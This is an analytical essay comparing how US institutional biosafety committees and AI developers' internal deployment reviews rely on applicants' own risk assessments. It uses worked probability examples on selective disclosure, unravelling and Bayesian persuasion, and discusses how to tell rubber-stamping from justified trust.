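# How Review Bodies Depend on Applicants' Own Risk Assessments, in Biosafety and AI Deployment

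## How a biosafety committee and an AI deployment review reach a decision

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a local committee that decides whether scientists may experiment with engineered genetic material. Every US institution that receives funding for such research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for biomedical research, must have one. In a deployment review, an AI developer decides whether a new model is safe enough to release to the public or to use inside the company. In both processes, the party that wants approval knows the most about the risk and writes the account that the reviewer reads.

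In biosafety, the applicant is the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the project. In AI, it is the team that wants to release the model. It makes sense for applicants to describe their own risks because usually nobody else can do it as well. The University of Minnesota's *Risk Assessment & Biosafety Containment Levels*, a guide for its researchers, asks the PI for the first risk assessment "as the subject expert" on the material. A committee that ignored the PI's account would know less about the risks. But applicants also want their projects or models to be approved.

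### From the protocol form to the approval letter

IBCs work under the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, first issued in 1976. In the April 2024 edition, NIH (2024) requires each committee to have at least five members who together can judge the safety of the research. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The committee must include a biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories and advises researchers, if the institution works at the two highest containment levels, grows cultures of more than ten litres, or makes gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows). Members who work on a project or have money in it may answer questions about it but take no other part in its review.

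The biosafety committee is local because safety depends on the place as well as the organism. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review of research applications* that a safety plan that suits one institution may be completely wrong for another with different facilities and a different tolerance for risk.

A protocol, the document in which the PI describes the planned work, uses two scales, each running from 1 to 4. The risk group describes the biological agent. Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults, and group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Agents in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, which may be treatable for group 3 but usually is not for group 4. The biosafety level describes the laboratory and how people work in it. Level 1 means an ordinary bench,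 gloves, a lab coat and a sink. Level 2 generally adds a biosafety cabinet (a ventilated enclosure for handling the agent) and equipment to decontaminate waste. At level 3, staff handle the agent only inside enclosed equipment, in a laboratory with controlled doors and ventilation that contains infectious aerosols. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, and many universities, including Minnesota, have no level 4 laboratory.

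The two numbers often match, but they need not. Dengue virus belongs to risk group 2, and staff can grow it in culture at level 2, yet the University of Minnesota notes that injecting it into animals often calls for more containment. In the other direction, a PI who uses a lentivirus that has lost the ability to replicate can ask for less containment than the group 3 parent virus would need. So somebody has to judge how far the particular experiment departs from the standard case, and NIH is frank about what kind of judgement this is: "Risk assessment is ultimately a subjective process." (Even the starting point is now open to question, since NIH's *Request for Comment* on a draft biosafety policy in August 2026 invited views on whether risk groups are still a useful baseline.)

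The PI makes the first judgement. At Minnesota, the PI proposes a biosafety level for each type of experiment and describes how staff will handle the material from when they make it until they destroy it. According to Texas A&M University-Kingsville's *IBC FAQs*, the PI there also sets the initial level, and the committee reviews it. Ohio State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) e-Protocol Guidance* (2023) calls the protocol itself "a comprehensive risk assessment". On that description, the application the PI writes is also the main evidence about its risk.

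The PI also makes an earlier choice about what sort of review the work needs. NIH sorts experiments by how much permission they require. A few need approval from both the NIH Director and the committee. A large middle category needs the committee's approval before work starts. Experiments that NIH considers suitable for level 1 can begin on the day the PI files the paperwork, with the committee's review to follow, and some work is exempt. The PI determines whether an experiment may start on the day of filing. If the PI wrongly decides that it may, the committee first reads about the experiment after it has begun.

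At Minnesota, administrative staff then check the file before the committee sees it. They look for gaps and contradictions between sections, and check the room numbers, protective equipment and decontamination methods. Other institutions give the biosafety officer a larger role. The University of Alabama's *Project Registration* policy makes approval depend on the officer inspecting the facility and sending the committee a risk assessment report. It also requires a laboratory inspection within the past year and completed safety training. By inspecting the facility, the officer can find out whether the cabinet exists and works, which the committee can't learn from the form. The officer can learn much less this way about how the modified organism will behave, and for that largely relies on the same form as everyone else.

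NIH lets each institution decide how its committee divides the reading. The chair commonly assigns a protocol to one or two members with relevant expertise, who study it closely and present it at the meeting, while the others read it more lightly. This is sensible when the agenda is long, but it means that most of the people voting rely on a colleague's reading of the PI's description.

At the meeting, the committee must make what NIH calls an "independent assessment" of the containment the work requires. The committee must reach its own conclusion, but it does not have to find evidence that the PI did not supply. For most agents, NIH lists factors to consider, such as virulence, infectious dose and route of spread, and leaves the members to decide how to weigh them. The committee also assesses the facilities, the procedures, and the training and expertise of the staff.

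The standard is firmer for some influenza experiments. If a virus carries a minority of its genes from certain highly pathogenic H5N1 bird flu strains, the work must take place under enhanced level 3 conditions unless the committee's own risk assessment supports level 2. Before lowering the level, the committee should consider whether evidence from at least two animal models, such as ferrets and mice, shows that the new virus replicates less and causes milder disease than its parent. The committee therefore knows in advance what evidence would be good enough, and the PI does not choose which question to settle, even if the PI runs the animal experiments.

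The committee can approve the protocol, ask for changes or refuse it, and it notifies the PI of the decision. An approval letter covers only the work the protocol describes, so the PI needs new approval for any change to that work. The PI must also report significant accidents and violations within 30 days. The biosafety officer inspects from time to time, and the committee periodically reviews ongoing work.

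### From internal tests to release

AI developers have no common rulebook of this kind, and the details differ between companies, but the order of events is much the same. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and test the safeguards meant to contain them. They then write up the results as a case that the risk is acceptable, and a senior body inside the company reads the case and decides or advises.

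OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sets out the company's tests. It covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model, and it describes tiers of capability for most of them. In the weapons category, a model reaches tier 2 if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach tier 3 is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Before release, staff run evaluations that stand in for these abilities, having decided beforehand which scores indicate that a model may have reached the next tier. They also weigh slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw harmful help out of the model. OpenAI may call in outside evaluators, but the framework does not commit it to doing so every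 time.

The tiers look a little like risk groups, but a biosafety committee can check the PI's risk group for a known agent against a list that NIH publishes. A deployment review has no such list. OpenAI wrote its own tiers, and its own staff judge which tier a new model has reached.

If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more protection. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. It documents the results in a model report and publishes details in a system card, the public description of a model's testing released at launch.

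The May 2026 document refers readers to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to explain who decides. In the April 2025 version of that framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the accompanying announcement, adds that the advisory group reviews the internal reports on the model and its safeguards and tells leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board committee can itself delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

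So the group that most resembles an IBC advises, and the executives who run the business decide. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from the time of the April 2025 revision, reported that the advisory group consisted of OpenAI staff whom the framework did not name. It also reported that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chaired the board committee, and that chief executive Sam Altman no longer sat on it. The people who produce the evidence may have changed since. Goryachev's personal website relays a Financial Times report of August 17, 2026, that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and spread biological and cyber evaluation across other groups. This account is second-hand, and it does not suggest that the testing stopped.

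Anthropic has moved away from judging models one release at a time. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, staff wrote a report arguing that a model fell short of a dangerous capability threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic reorganised the policy around risk reports, in which it argues that the risk across all its deployed models is acceptable. The latest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), has been in effect since July 8.

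Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is low. This helps a reviewer, who can accept one claim and attack the next. Some claims are much harder to attack than others, such as Claim 7, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This means that the company has not overlooked an important route to harm, and a reader who has only the report is badly placed to find what it leaves out. The report also covers the review that a model goes through before Anthropic's staff may use it, and includes an assessment of the report's argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

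The approval rules add steps in special cases. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. If a model is highly capable and the company has heavily redacted the report, an independent third party reviews it. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the Trust also gained the power in April to request an outside review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

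Google DeepMind follows a similar order under its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels goes on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the written safety case adequate.

An AI deployment review relies on judgement, as a biosafety review does. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

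### Who writes the rules, and what there is to test

An IBC applies rules that neither it nor the PI wrote. Once an institution takes NIH funds for recombinant research, the NIH Guidelines apply to all such research there, whoever funds it. A violation in one laboratory can lead NIH to suspend or end its funding for other recombinant research at the institution, or to require prior approval of every such project. A committee member who has to reject a colleague's proposal can cite these rules and penalties.

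Most deployment reviews apply a policy that the company wrote for itself. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0, and it published five versions between late February and early July 2026. The May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic logs these changes publicly, and a young field probably needs to revise its thresholds often, but a principal investigator applying to a biosafety committee cannot change the risk groups from one protocol to the next.

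The contrast is only partial. OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so part of its process now has a legal basis, although the company still drew up the tiers itself. The NIH rules are binding as a condition of funding, and NIH only encourages other institutions to follow them.

The two reviews also differ in what the reviewer could examine. When an IBC meets, the engineered organism usually does not exist yet, so the committee has to predict its properties instead of measuring them. If an organism will combine sequences from several sources, NIH suggests first considering the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that each sequence will do what it did in its original host. It also warns that the combination may be more dangerous than any of its parts.

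An AI model, by contrast, already exists when it is reviewed. A reviewer with access can rerun the developer's tests or devise new ones, while a biosafety committee can't test a virus that has only been proposed. But testing may not reveal everything a model can do, and OpenAI itself treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may later do in real use. Reviewing a model after it is trained also makes refusal more expensive. A developer that decides against release has already paid for the training, whereas a PI whose protocol is rejected loses a plan and the weeks spent writing it.

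## What reviewers take on trust, and how true evidence can mislead them

A reviewer may rely on an applicant for four things: facts, test results, interpretation and classification. Facts are statements about what the applicant has made or is going to do, such as which gene goes into a virus or which version of an AI model the public will get. Test results are measurements, such as how often a model completed a hacking task. Interpretation is deciding what a result means. If the model failed the hacking task, perhaps it can't hack, or perhaps the testers prompted it badly. Classification puts the case into a category in the rules, such as biosafety level 2 or a developer's second tier of capability.

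A mistake about the facts undermines every judgment that depends on them. If the PI has described a virus wrongly, a committee can apply the NIH rules correctly and still choose the wrong biosafety level. NIH asks the committee to assess the classification and, to some extent, the interpretation independently, but the facts can still all come from the PI. Reviewers of AI models are in a similar position, and sometimes the applicant's own staff supply the interpretation too. Anthropic, for example, has used a survey of its staff as evidence of what a model could do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has criticised this practice.

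### A routine protocol, field by field

Suppose a PI wants to put MYC, a gene that can drive cancer, into human cells growing in a dish. The laboratory uses a lentiviral vector, usually a version of HIV that lacks the genes it needs to reproduce. The vector enters a cell and inserts the new gene into the cell's DNA. A worker who pricks a finger with the vector won't develop a spreading infection, but it could insert MYC into some of the worker's own cells.

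Ohio State University lists what its committee wants to know about such vectors, with examples of low-risk and high-risk answers. The protocol below is invented, but most of its fields follow that list.

| Field | What the PI writes | Kind of claim | Could the committee check it without the PI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted gene | MYC | Fact | Partly. The literature covers what MYC does, but only sequencing shows that the tube contains it. |
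| Vector design | Four plasmids (rings of DNA); less than two-thirds of the viral genome | Fact | Yes for a standard kit, from the supplier's map. No if the laboratory has altered it. |
| Replication | The vector cannot reproduce | Interpretation of the design, or a test result | The reasoning, yes. A particular batch, only by testing it. |
| Host range | A coat protein that lets the vector enter human cells | Fact | Yes, if the protein is a common one. |
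| Amounts | Under a million infectious units per millilitre; 50 millilitres at a time | Fact about future work | No. An inspector could look at records later. |
| Equipment | Biosafety cabinet; sealed centrifuge cups | Fact | Yes, by visiting. |
| Working practices | No needles; double gloves | Fact about future work | Only on the day of a visit. |
| Effects of exposure | Small risk of cancer; no onward spread | Interpretation | Yes, if a member knows the field. |
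| Containment | Biosafety level 2 | Classification | Yes, if the answers above are right. |

The committee is best able to check the last row, because the rules are public and any competent member can work out the containment from the other answers, though this takes judgement. In Ohio State's examples, a cancer gene and the ability to infect human cells point to high risk, while splitting the viral genes over four plasmids and deleting most of the viral genome point to low risk. (Using more plasmids makes it less likely that the genes recombine into a virus that can reproduce.) The PI is supposed to call the vector "high-risk" or "low-risk" based on these rows, but the guidance doesn't explain how to weigh them together. A committee that disagrees with the PI can at least see the rows and weigh them itself. It can also look at what other institutions do. The University of Minnesota, for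 example, expects double gloves, disposable sleeves, eye protection and an N95 mask for level 2 work with lentiviruses that might cause cancer.

The replication row is more of a problem, because a good design makes a reproducing virus very unlikely but doesn't show that a particular batch is free of one. Manufacturers of certain cell therapies have to test the finished product for reproducing virus before it goes into a patient, according to Eisenman, Debold and Riddle (2021), in *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research*. Ohio State's questions about laboratory vectors do not include such a test. This may well be reasonable, since nobody is going to inject the cells into a person, but the committee is accepting an inference from the design where a clinical reviewer would have a test result.

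Nobody can verify the amounts before the work happens. Ohio State's examples put the line between low and high risk at a million infectious units per millilitre and at 100 millilitres of production. A laboratory that promises to stay below both may later find that the experiment works better with a stronger preparation. The PI should then apply for an amendment, and the committee relies on the PI to notice and do so.

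A PI can also omit something before any of these fields appears. Ohio State's software opens with yes-or-no questions, and the PI's answers determine which sections the form will contain. If the PI answers no to the question about animals, the committee has no animal section to read. An attentive administrator will catch the mistake if the summary mentions mice, but not if the PI has left them out of the summary too. Ohio State closes one gap of this kind by requiring PIs to file a protocol even for work with engineered genetic material that the NIH Guidelines exempt, so that the committee can confirm the exemption.

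The guidance says that the protocol should show that the PI understands the risks and how to control them, not convince the committee that the work is without risk. For that reason, Ohio State does not accept generic lines such as "appropriate PPE will be used", or a risk assessment copied from another institution. This is a sensible rule, since a vague answer suggests that the PI may not understand the risks. But it works better against carelessness than against omission, because a PI who understands a risk well can still leave out an inconvenient result.

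The committee can check most of this protocol for itself, because most of the materials are standard, others have written about them at length, and a biosafety officer can inspect the room. It can check less as the laboratory moves away from standard materials, because each home-made change means that only the PI can supply information the committee could otherwise have looked up.

### When the applicant did not make the product

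In a gene-transfer trial, doctors give patients engineered genetic material, and the trial site needs approval from an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The doctor who applies usually gets the product from a pharmaceutical company and may know little about how the company made it. Eisenman and colleagues report that IBCs "sometimes face difficulties in obtaining the necessary information" to assess the risk of these trials.

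The committee starts with the investigator's brochure, in which the company summarises what it knows about the product and usually describes the design. If the brochure has too little detail, the committee can have the trial staff ask the company for more. If that fails, it can request the part of the manufacturing file that covers the design. The committee knows this information exists because the company must submit the file to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, before the trial starts. But companies treat the file as confidential and may hesitate to share it without a good reason.

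Eisenman and colleagues give no figures for how often committees can't get the information they need. All three work for Advarra, which runs biosafety committees commercially, and they favour wider use of commercial committees, so they have some reason to dwell on the problems of local ones. But the difficulty arises because committees depend on the product's maker for information, and a commercial committee would start from the same brochure. It might get answers faster if it reviews the same trial for dozens of hospitals and deals with the maker directly. Committees have also had less federal guidance since 2019, when NIH removed the appendix that contained most of its advice on reviewing these trials.

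*Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined 109 brochures from early drug trials that three German ethics committees had approved. The brochures described 708 animal studies of whether the drug worked, and only 6% of these studies found no effect. Of the 91 brochures that contained any such study, only 16 included one that found no effect. The committees also had little information for judging the quality of the studies. The brochures mentioned random assignment of animals in 4% of the studies and blinding in none, and for 89% of the studies they cited no published report that a committee member could look up.

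Wieschowski and colleagues consider three explanations. Companies may have left out disappointing studies, small unblinded studies may have exaggerated the drugs' benefits, or only drugs with consistently good results may have reached human trials. They find the last improbable, because studies in which a drug fails help to establish the right dose and timing, and so belong in a brochure even for an excellent drug. But their data cannot show which explanation is right. They also studied ethics committees and evidence of benefit, while an IBC reads the same kind of document for evidence of risk. Still, a committee reading one of these brochures could not have told the three explanations apart, and that problem carries over to IBCs.

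### How many tests did the applicant run?

Selective disclosure means submitting true evidence chosen because it favours approval. The damage it does is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose that 20% of proposals are dangerous, and that a test flags 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The test passes 60 of the dangerous ones and 720 of the safe ones, so 60 of the 780 proposals that pass, or 7.7%, are dangerous. A reviewer who sees that a proposal passed, and knows that the applicant ran only one test, should lower the estimated probability that the proposal is dangerous from 20% to 7.7%.

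Now suppose that each applicant runs three independent tests and shows the reviewer only one pass. A dangerous proposal fails all three 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so 66% of dangerous proposals will pass at least once, as will nearly all the safe ones. Of the 1,000 applicants, about 931 can show a pass, and about 131 of those, or 14.1%, have a dangerous proposal. A reviewer who believes the risk is 7.7% has underestimated it by nearly half, although the pass is genuine and nobody has said anything false.

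| What the reviewer learns | Chance that the proposal is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test results | 20% |
| One test, one pass | 7.7% |
| One pass, picked from three tests with unknown results | 14.1% |
| Three tests, three passes | 0.9% |
| Three tests, two passes | 16.3% |
| Three tests, one pass | 80.3% |

When an applicant reports a single passed test, the probability of danger could be anywhere from 0.9% to 80.3%. To place a proposal within that range, the reviewer needs to know how many tests were run, which a register of all tests would show, and then the results of the unreported ones. If the applicant had ten tests to pick from, one reported pass is almost worthless as evidence of safety, because the probability of danger is still 19.5%.

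The 0.9% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If all three have the same blind spot, a dangerous proposal that passes one will pass the others, and in the worst case three passes are no better evidence of safety than one. An applicant who honestly reports many passes can therefore also mislead a reviewer.

AI developers have many opportunities to choose which results to report, whether or not they take them. They can run one test with several sets of instructions, or on several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions without reporting it, and whether the results they report come from a different version than the one they released. It also asks how they handle the "file drawer", the results that never get published. These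 are the right questions, because without the answers an outside reader can't tell which line of the table above applies to a good score.

### Why hiding evidence should not work

In 1981 two economists argued that selective disclosure should be self-defeating. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about it, but he may say as little as he likes. If he announces that a box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer will conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Anticipating this, the seller may as well announce the true number. Economists call this process unravelling.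 Sellers with the best boxes disclose first, then those with the next best disclose to avoid being lumped with the rest, and so on down.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for what he calls games of persuasion, such as a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In his model, the interested party holds several pieces of data and may conceal but not falsify any of them. If communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding, the decision-maker should assume that any missing data are very unfavourable. The interested party's best response is then to disclose everything.

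The three tests show how this would work. A reviewer who knows that the applicant ran three tests, and is shown only one pass, should assume the other two failed and put the chance of danger at 80%. An applicant with two passes will therefore show both, to lower the figure to 16%, and an applicant with three will show all three. This result is attractive to anyone who designs review systems, because the reviewer ends up with all the evidence without having to search for it.

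However, it assumes that the reviewer knows what evidence exists and can verify what the applicant says, and that disclosure places little burden on the applicant.

A biosafety committee knows quite well what evidence exists for a routine protocol. The form has a field for the number of plasmids the PI will use, every PI knows the number, and the committee would notice a blank. But if the PI has run a pilot experiment with a worrying result and doesn't report it, nothing on the form shows that it is missing. A reader of an AI developer's published report is in a weaker position still, because the developer decides which tests to run and may have left dozens out of the report.

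A little doubt about whether an applicant has run a test is enough to protect one who failed it. In the earlier example of a single test, if half of applicants have run it and the reviewer can't tell which, those who passed will show the result, and those who failed will stay silent along with those who never ran it. A silent applicant's proposal is then dangerous 28% of the time, compared with 64% for a known failure. Treating every silent applicant as a failure would be unfair to the many who never ran the test, but a reviewer who doesn't do so will be too lenient with those who failed.

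The committee can verify some parts of a protocol but not others, and the split is much the same as in the table of fields. It can confirm the design of a standard vector and the presence of a cabinet, but not next year's working practices. A third party could in principle repeat an AI developer's tests, but developers have not always provided for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated what was evidently Anthropic's then-current policy at 90% for its commitments to share results but 50% for replication, because the policy did not require any third party to repeat the tests. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.) The unravelling argument depends on both sharing and replication, because publishing a score only helps if a false score would get the developer into trouble.

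Applicants lose little by filling in a protocol form, but handing over the manufacturing file for a gene therapy could expose valuable information to competitors. AI developers also have to consider that a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task might help somebody else repeat it. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers how they weigh transparency against that kind of misuse. Because safe applicants may also have good reasons to withhold information, a reviewer can't infer the worst when an applicant does so. In an AI company, this problem should be smaller for the internal group that reviews a release than for the public, since developers risk little by showing a colleague a sensitive result, though the group still has to know which tests to ask about.

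So unravelling probably describes the routine parts of a biosafety form fairly well, but an AI developer's public report poorly. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), drawing on economic research, notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice. Sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, or make their products so complicated that buyers can't find it. The paper argues that developers can curate their published descriptions of AI models in the same way, though it infers this from the theory and does not count cases.

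### When the applicant designs the test

Even if the reviewer sees every result of every test, the applicant can still gain by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor decides which witnesses and forensic tests to use, and the law obliges him to report whatever they reveal. 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the investigation well, the prosecutor gets convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation, and reasons perfectly.

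The same thing can happen in a safety review. Suppose that 70% of proposals are safe and that the reviewer approves a proposal when it is at least 90% likely to be safe. With no test, the reviewer refuses everything, because 70% isn't enough. With a perfect test, the reviewer approves the 70% that are safe. The applicant can do better than either by offering a test that passes every safe proposal and 26% of the unsafe ones (7/27, to be exact). Out of 1,000 proposals, all 700 safe ones pass, and so do about 78 of the 300 unsafe ones. A proposal that passes is then 90% likely to be safe, which is just enough for the reviewer to approve it. The applicant gets 78% of proposals approved, and one in ten of those is unsafe.

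The reviewer has made no error here, because each proposal that passes does meet the reviewer's standard. But the reviewer would have done equally well by refusing everybody. A 90% standard implies that one unsafe approval does as much harm as nine safe ones do good, so the 78 unsafe approvals cancel out the benefit of the 700 safe ones.

A reviewer would also find it hard to recognise a test like this from its record. It never fails a safe proposal, so a review of past refusals will find that all of them were correct. Its only errors are approvals of unsafe proposals, and these may not come to light for years, if at all.

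The model doesn't require a cunning applicant. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender knows no more about the case than the receiver does, and all that matters is who designs the test. An AI developer could end up with a similar test by accident. A false alarm about a safe model is annoying and obvious, so staff will look into it and fix the test. They will seldom notice when a dangerous model passes, so after repeated fixes the test may pass nearly all safe models and many dangerous ones. Half-hearted testing has the same effect. If the testers spend too little time on a model or use poor tools, safe models will look safe, but so will some dangerous ones.

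The prosecutor's trick requires the sender to commit to a test and report the result, and Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medicine as a real example. Researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone if they want a leading journal to consider it, and drug companies submit their trial designs to the FDA in advance. Such rules are a good answer to selective disclosure because they make it harder to hide a result, but they don't ensure that the test is a good one, so somebody also has to judge the design.

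Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would serve the sender better, so with these numbers an applicant can win approval at most 78% of the time from a reviewer who reasons correctly. A reviewer who doesn't ask how the test works may approve far more. A stricter standard also forces a better test. If the reviewer insists on 99% confidence, the applicant's best option is a test that lets through 2.4% of unsafe proposals. But if everyone knows that the reviewer will accept 90% in the end, the applicant has no reason to offer anything better.

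The more direct solution is for someone other than the applicant to choose the test. NIH does a little of this for the bird flu experiments mentioned earlier, by naming the animal evidence that committees should look for before they lower containment. AI developers, however, mostly write their own tests.

### Applicants who would suffer from an accident

A natural objection is that applicants know the most about their work and have good reason to describe its risks honestly, because they would be among the first to suffer if it went wrong. The PI's own students handle the vector. An accident could injure them, shut the laboratory and, if it involved a violation, threaten the whole institution's NIH funding.

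Grossman considers products whose quality is too costly to check even after the sale, and argues that the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead. Buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty of trying to mislead them, so sellers of good and bad products alike offer a full one. Buyers therefore can't judge a product's quality from its warranty, but the warranty moves the cost of a breakdown from them to the seller. Similarly, an applicant whom an accident would badly hurt bears some of the harm from a bad project, but unlike a warranty, that doesn't help the other victims.

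An applicant has reason to drop an unsafe project only if its own expected loss from an accident exceeds the value of approval. Suppose that approval is worth 1 to the applicant, and that an unsafe project has a one in fifty chance of an accident that would impose a loss of 20 on the applicant and 1,000 on everyone else. The applicant's expected loss is 0.4, so it wants approval even though the expected loss to others is 20. If the applicant would instead lose 100 in an accident, its expected loss is 2, and it would rather drop the project. That applicant, like the reviewer, wants a test to catch every unsafe proposal. Partly aligning their interests is less reassuring than it sounds, because Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' interests closer together can sometimes reduce how much information gets through.

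The MYC protocol comes fairly close to the good case, because the people at risk are in the room. But the harm could still be slow to appear. Eisenman and colleagues note that the FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after treatment with cells modified by such vectors, because the inserted gene might cause cancer. A student who fell ill a decade after a needle injury might never connect the two, and the PI might never hear about the illness.

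If a virus spreads from person to person, most of its possible victims are outside the laboratory and gain nothing from the PI's publications. Similarly, if an AI model helps somebody make a weapon, the developer could lose customers or face lawsuits, but almost all of the people hurt would be strangers. The argument from self-interest is therefore weakest for the projects that could do the most damage. It also assumes that the applicant has noticed the danger. A PI who works with the vector every day has good reason to want it to be safe, but can still be wrong about whether a batch contains virus that can replicate.

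## Telling rubber-stamping from justified trust: the evidence on committees

Biosafety committees and the groups that review AI releases accept much of what applicants tell them without checking it, and often they are right to. But a reviewer is rubber-stamping an application if the review could not have detected a problem, because the approval then did not depend on the true risk. One way to tell rubber-stamping from justified trust is to ask whether anyone would have noticed if the same application had contained a serious flaw.

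A committee that accepts a supplier's map of a standard viral vector without sequencing the vector itself has some reason to trust the map, because many laboratories use the same kit and one of them would probably have found any error. A committee that accepts whatever biosafety level the PI has written on the form would have approved level 1 as readily as level 2. The protocol may be safe in both cases, but the second committee did not read the form, so its approval is right only if the PI chose the right level.

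The difference matters to anyone who relies on the approval. Suppose that 20% of protocols are dangerous as submitted. If a committee approves 98% of both the safe and the dangerous ones, an approved protocol is still 20% likely to be dangerous. If it approves 98% of the safe ones but only 30% of the dangerous ones, the likelihood falls to about 7%.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Critics often point to how rarely committees refuse anything. In *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, Varga (2013) reviewed 19 studies of the committees that approve animal experiments and found disagreement about what a high approval rate shows. Some people take it as a sign that the committees do not work well, while others reply that there is no standard for how many proposals a committee should reject.

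The reply is good, because very different committees can have the same approval rate. Suppose three institutions each receive 100 protocols, ten of which have a serious flaw.

| What happens | Protocols approved | Approved with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The biosafety officer gets nine of the flaws fixed before the meeting, and the committee approves everything | 100 | 1 |
| Nobody reads the protocols, and the committee approves everything | 100 | 10 |
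| The committee refuses ten protocols at random | 90 | 9, on average |

Two of these institutions approve every protocol, yet one lets through ten times as many flawed protocols as the other. At the institution that refuses at random, one in ten approved protocols is flawed, which is no better than if nobody had read them, even though its refusals make it look stricter than the other two.

At the institution with the careful officer, the committee's vote may be a formality, but the process as a whole is not a rubber stamp. Real institutions work this way to some extent. At Vanderbilt, for example, staff review applications before the committee does (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *IBC overview*). The arrangement depends on capable staff, though. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that biosafety jobs often pay badly and have high turnover, and that institutions can't charge the staff's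 salaries to federal research grants. They warn that an institution short of resources may give its committee too little information or incorrect information. If a good officer leaves and the committee keeps approving everything, the approval rate will not change.

A clean safety record is also weak evidence. An institution might have 500 approved protocols, ten of which have a serious flaw that nobody noticed. If each flaw has a 1% chance of causing an accident in any given year, the institution has a 37% chance of going ten years without an accident.

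### What an outsider could look for

The changes a committee demands are better evidence of scrutiny than its refusals are. A committee that raises the containment level from 1 to 2 has disagreed with the PI about the risk, and the PI must spend time and money to comply. A count of changes should leave out clerical ones, such as a corrected room number, because a committee can ask for those without thinking about the risk.

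In a study that Varga describes, Hau and colleagues examined the minutes of Swedish animal committees from 1989 to 2000. They found that the committees approved the great majority of applications, but 18.1% only after changes. Most of the changes they analysed were refinements, meaning ways to make the experiment less harmful to the animals. This is evidence against pure rubber-stamping. However, several of the projects that needed changes were up for renewal, so a committee had already approved them once. Standards may have risen since then, or the committee may have missed something the first time.

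Counting changes has a weakness too, since a committee with a careful officer will find little left to change. An outsider would need to see the drafts from before the meeting as well as the final protocol.

Minutes can also show whether members asked about the particular experiment. A member who asks how the laboratory will keep two viruses apart has read the protocol and thought about it. But a secretary may summarize an hour's discussion in one line, and a committee can ask good questions and then ignore the answers.

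The most direct test is to write realistic protocols with deliberate errors, such as a containment level too low for the stated vector, and put them on the committee's agenda. If the committee misses 20 out of 20 planted errors, its detection rate for errors of that kind is probably below 14%, because a committee with a 14% rate would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time.

Some of the faults should be invisible on the form, such as a worrying pilot result that the PI has left out. A committee might catch every containment level that is set too low but miss every omission, however carefully its members read. It would then be checking for mistaken classification while rubber-stamping selective disclosure. So the answer to whether a committee is a rubber stamp may differ for each kind of problem.

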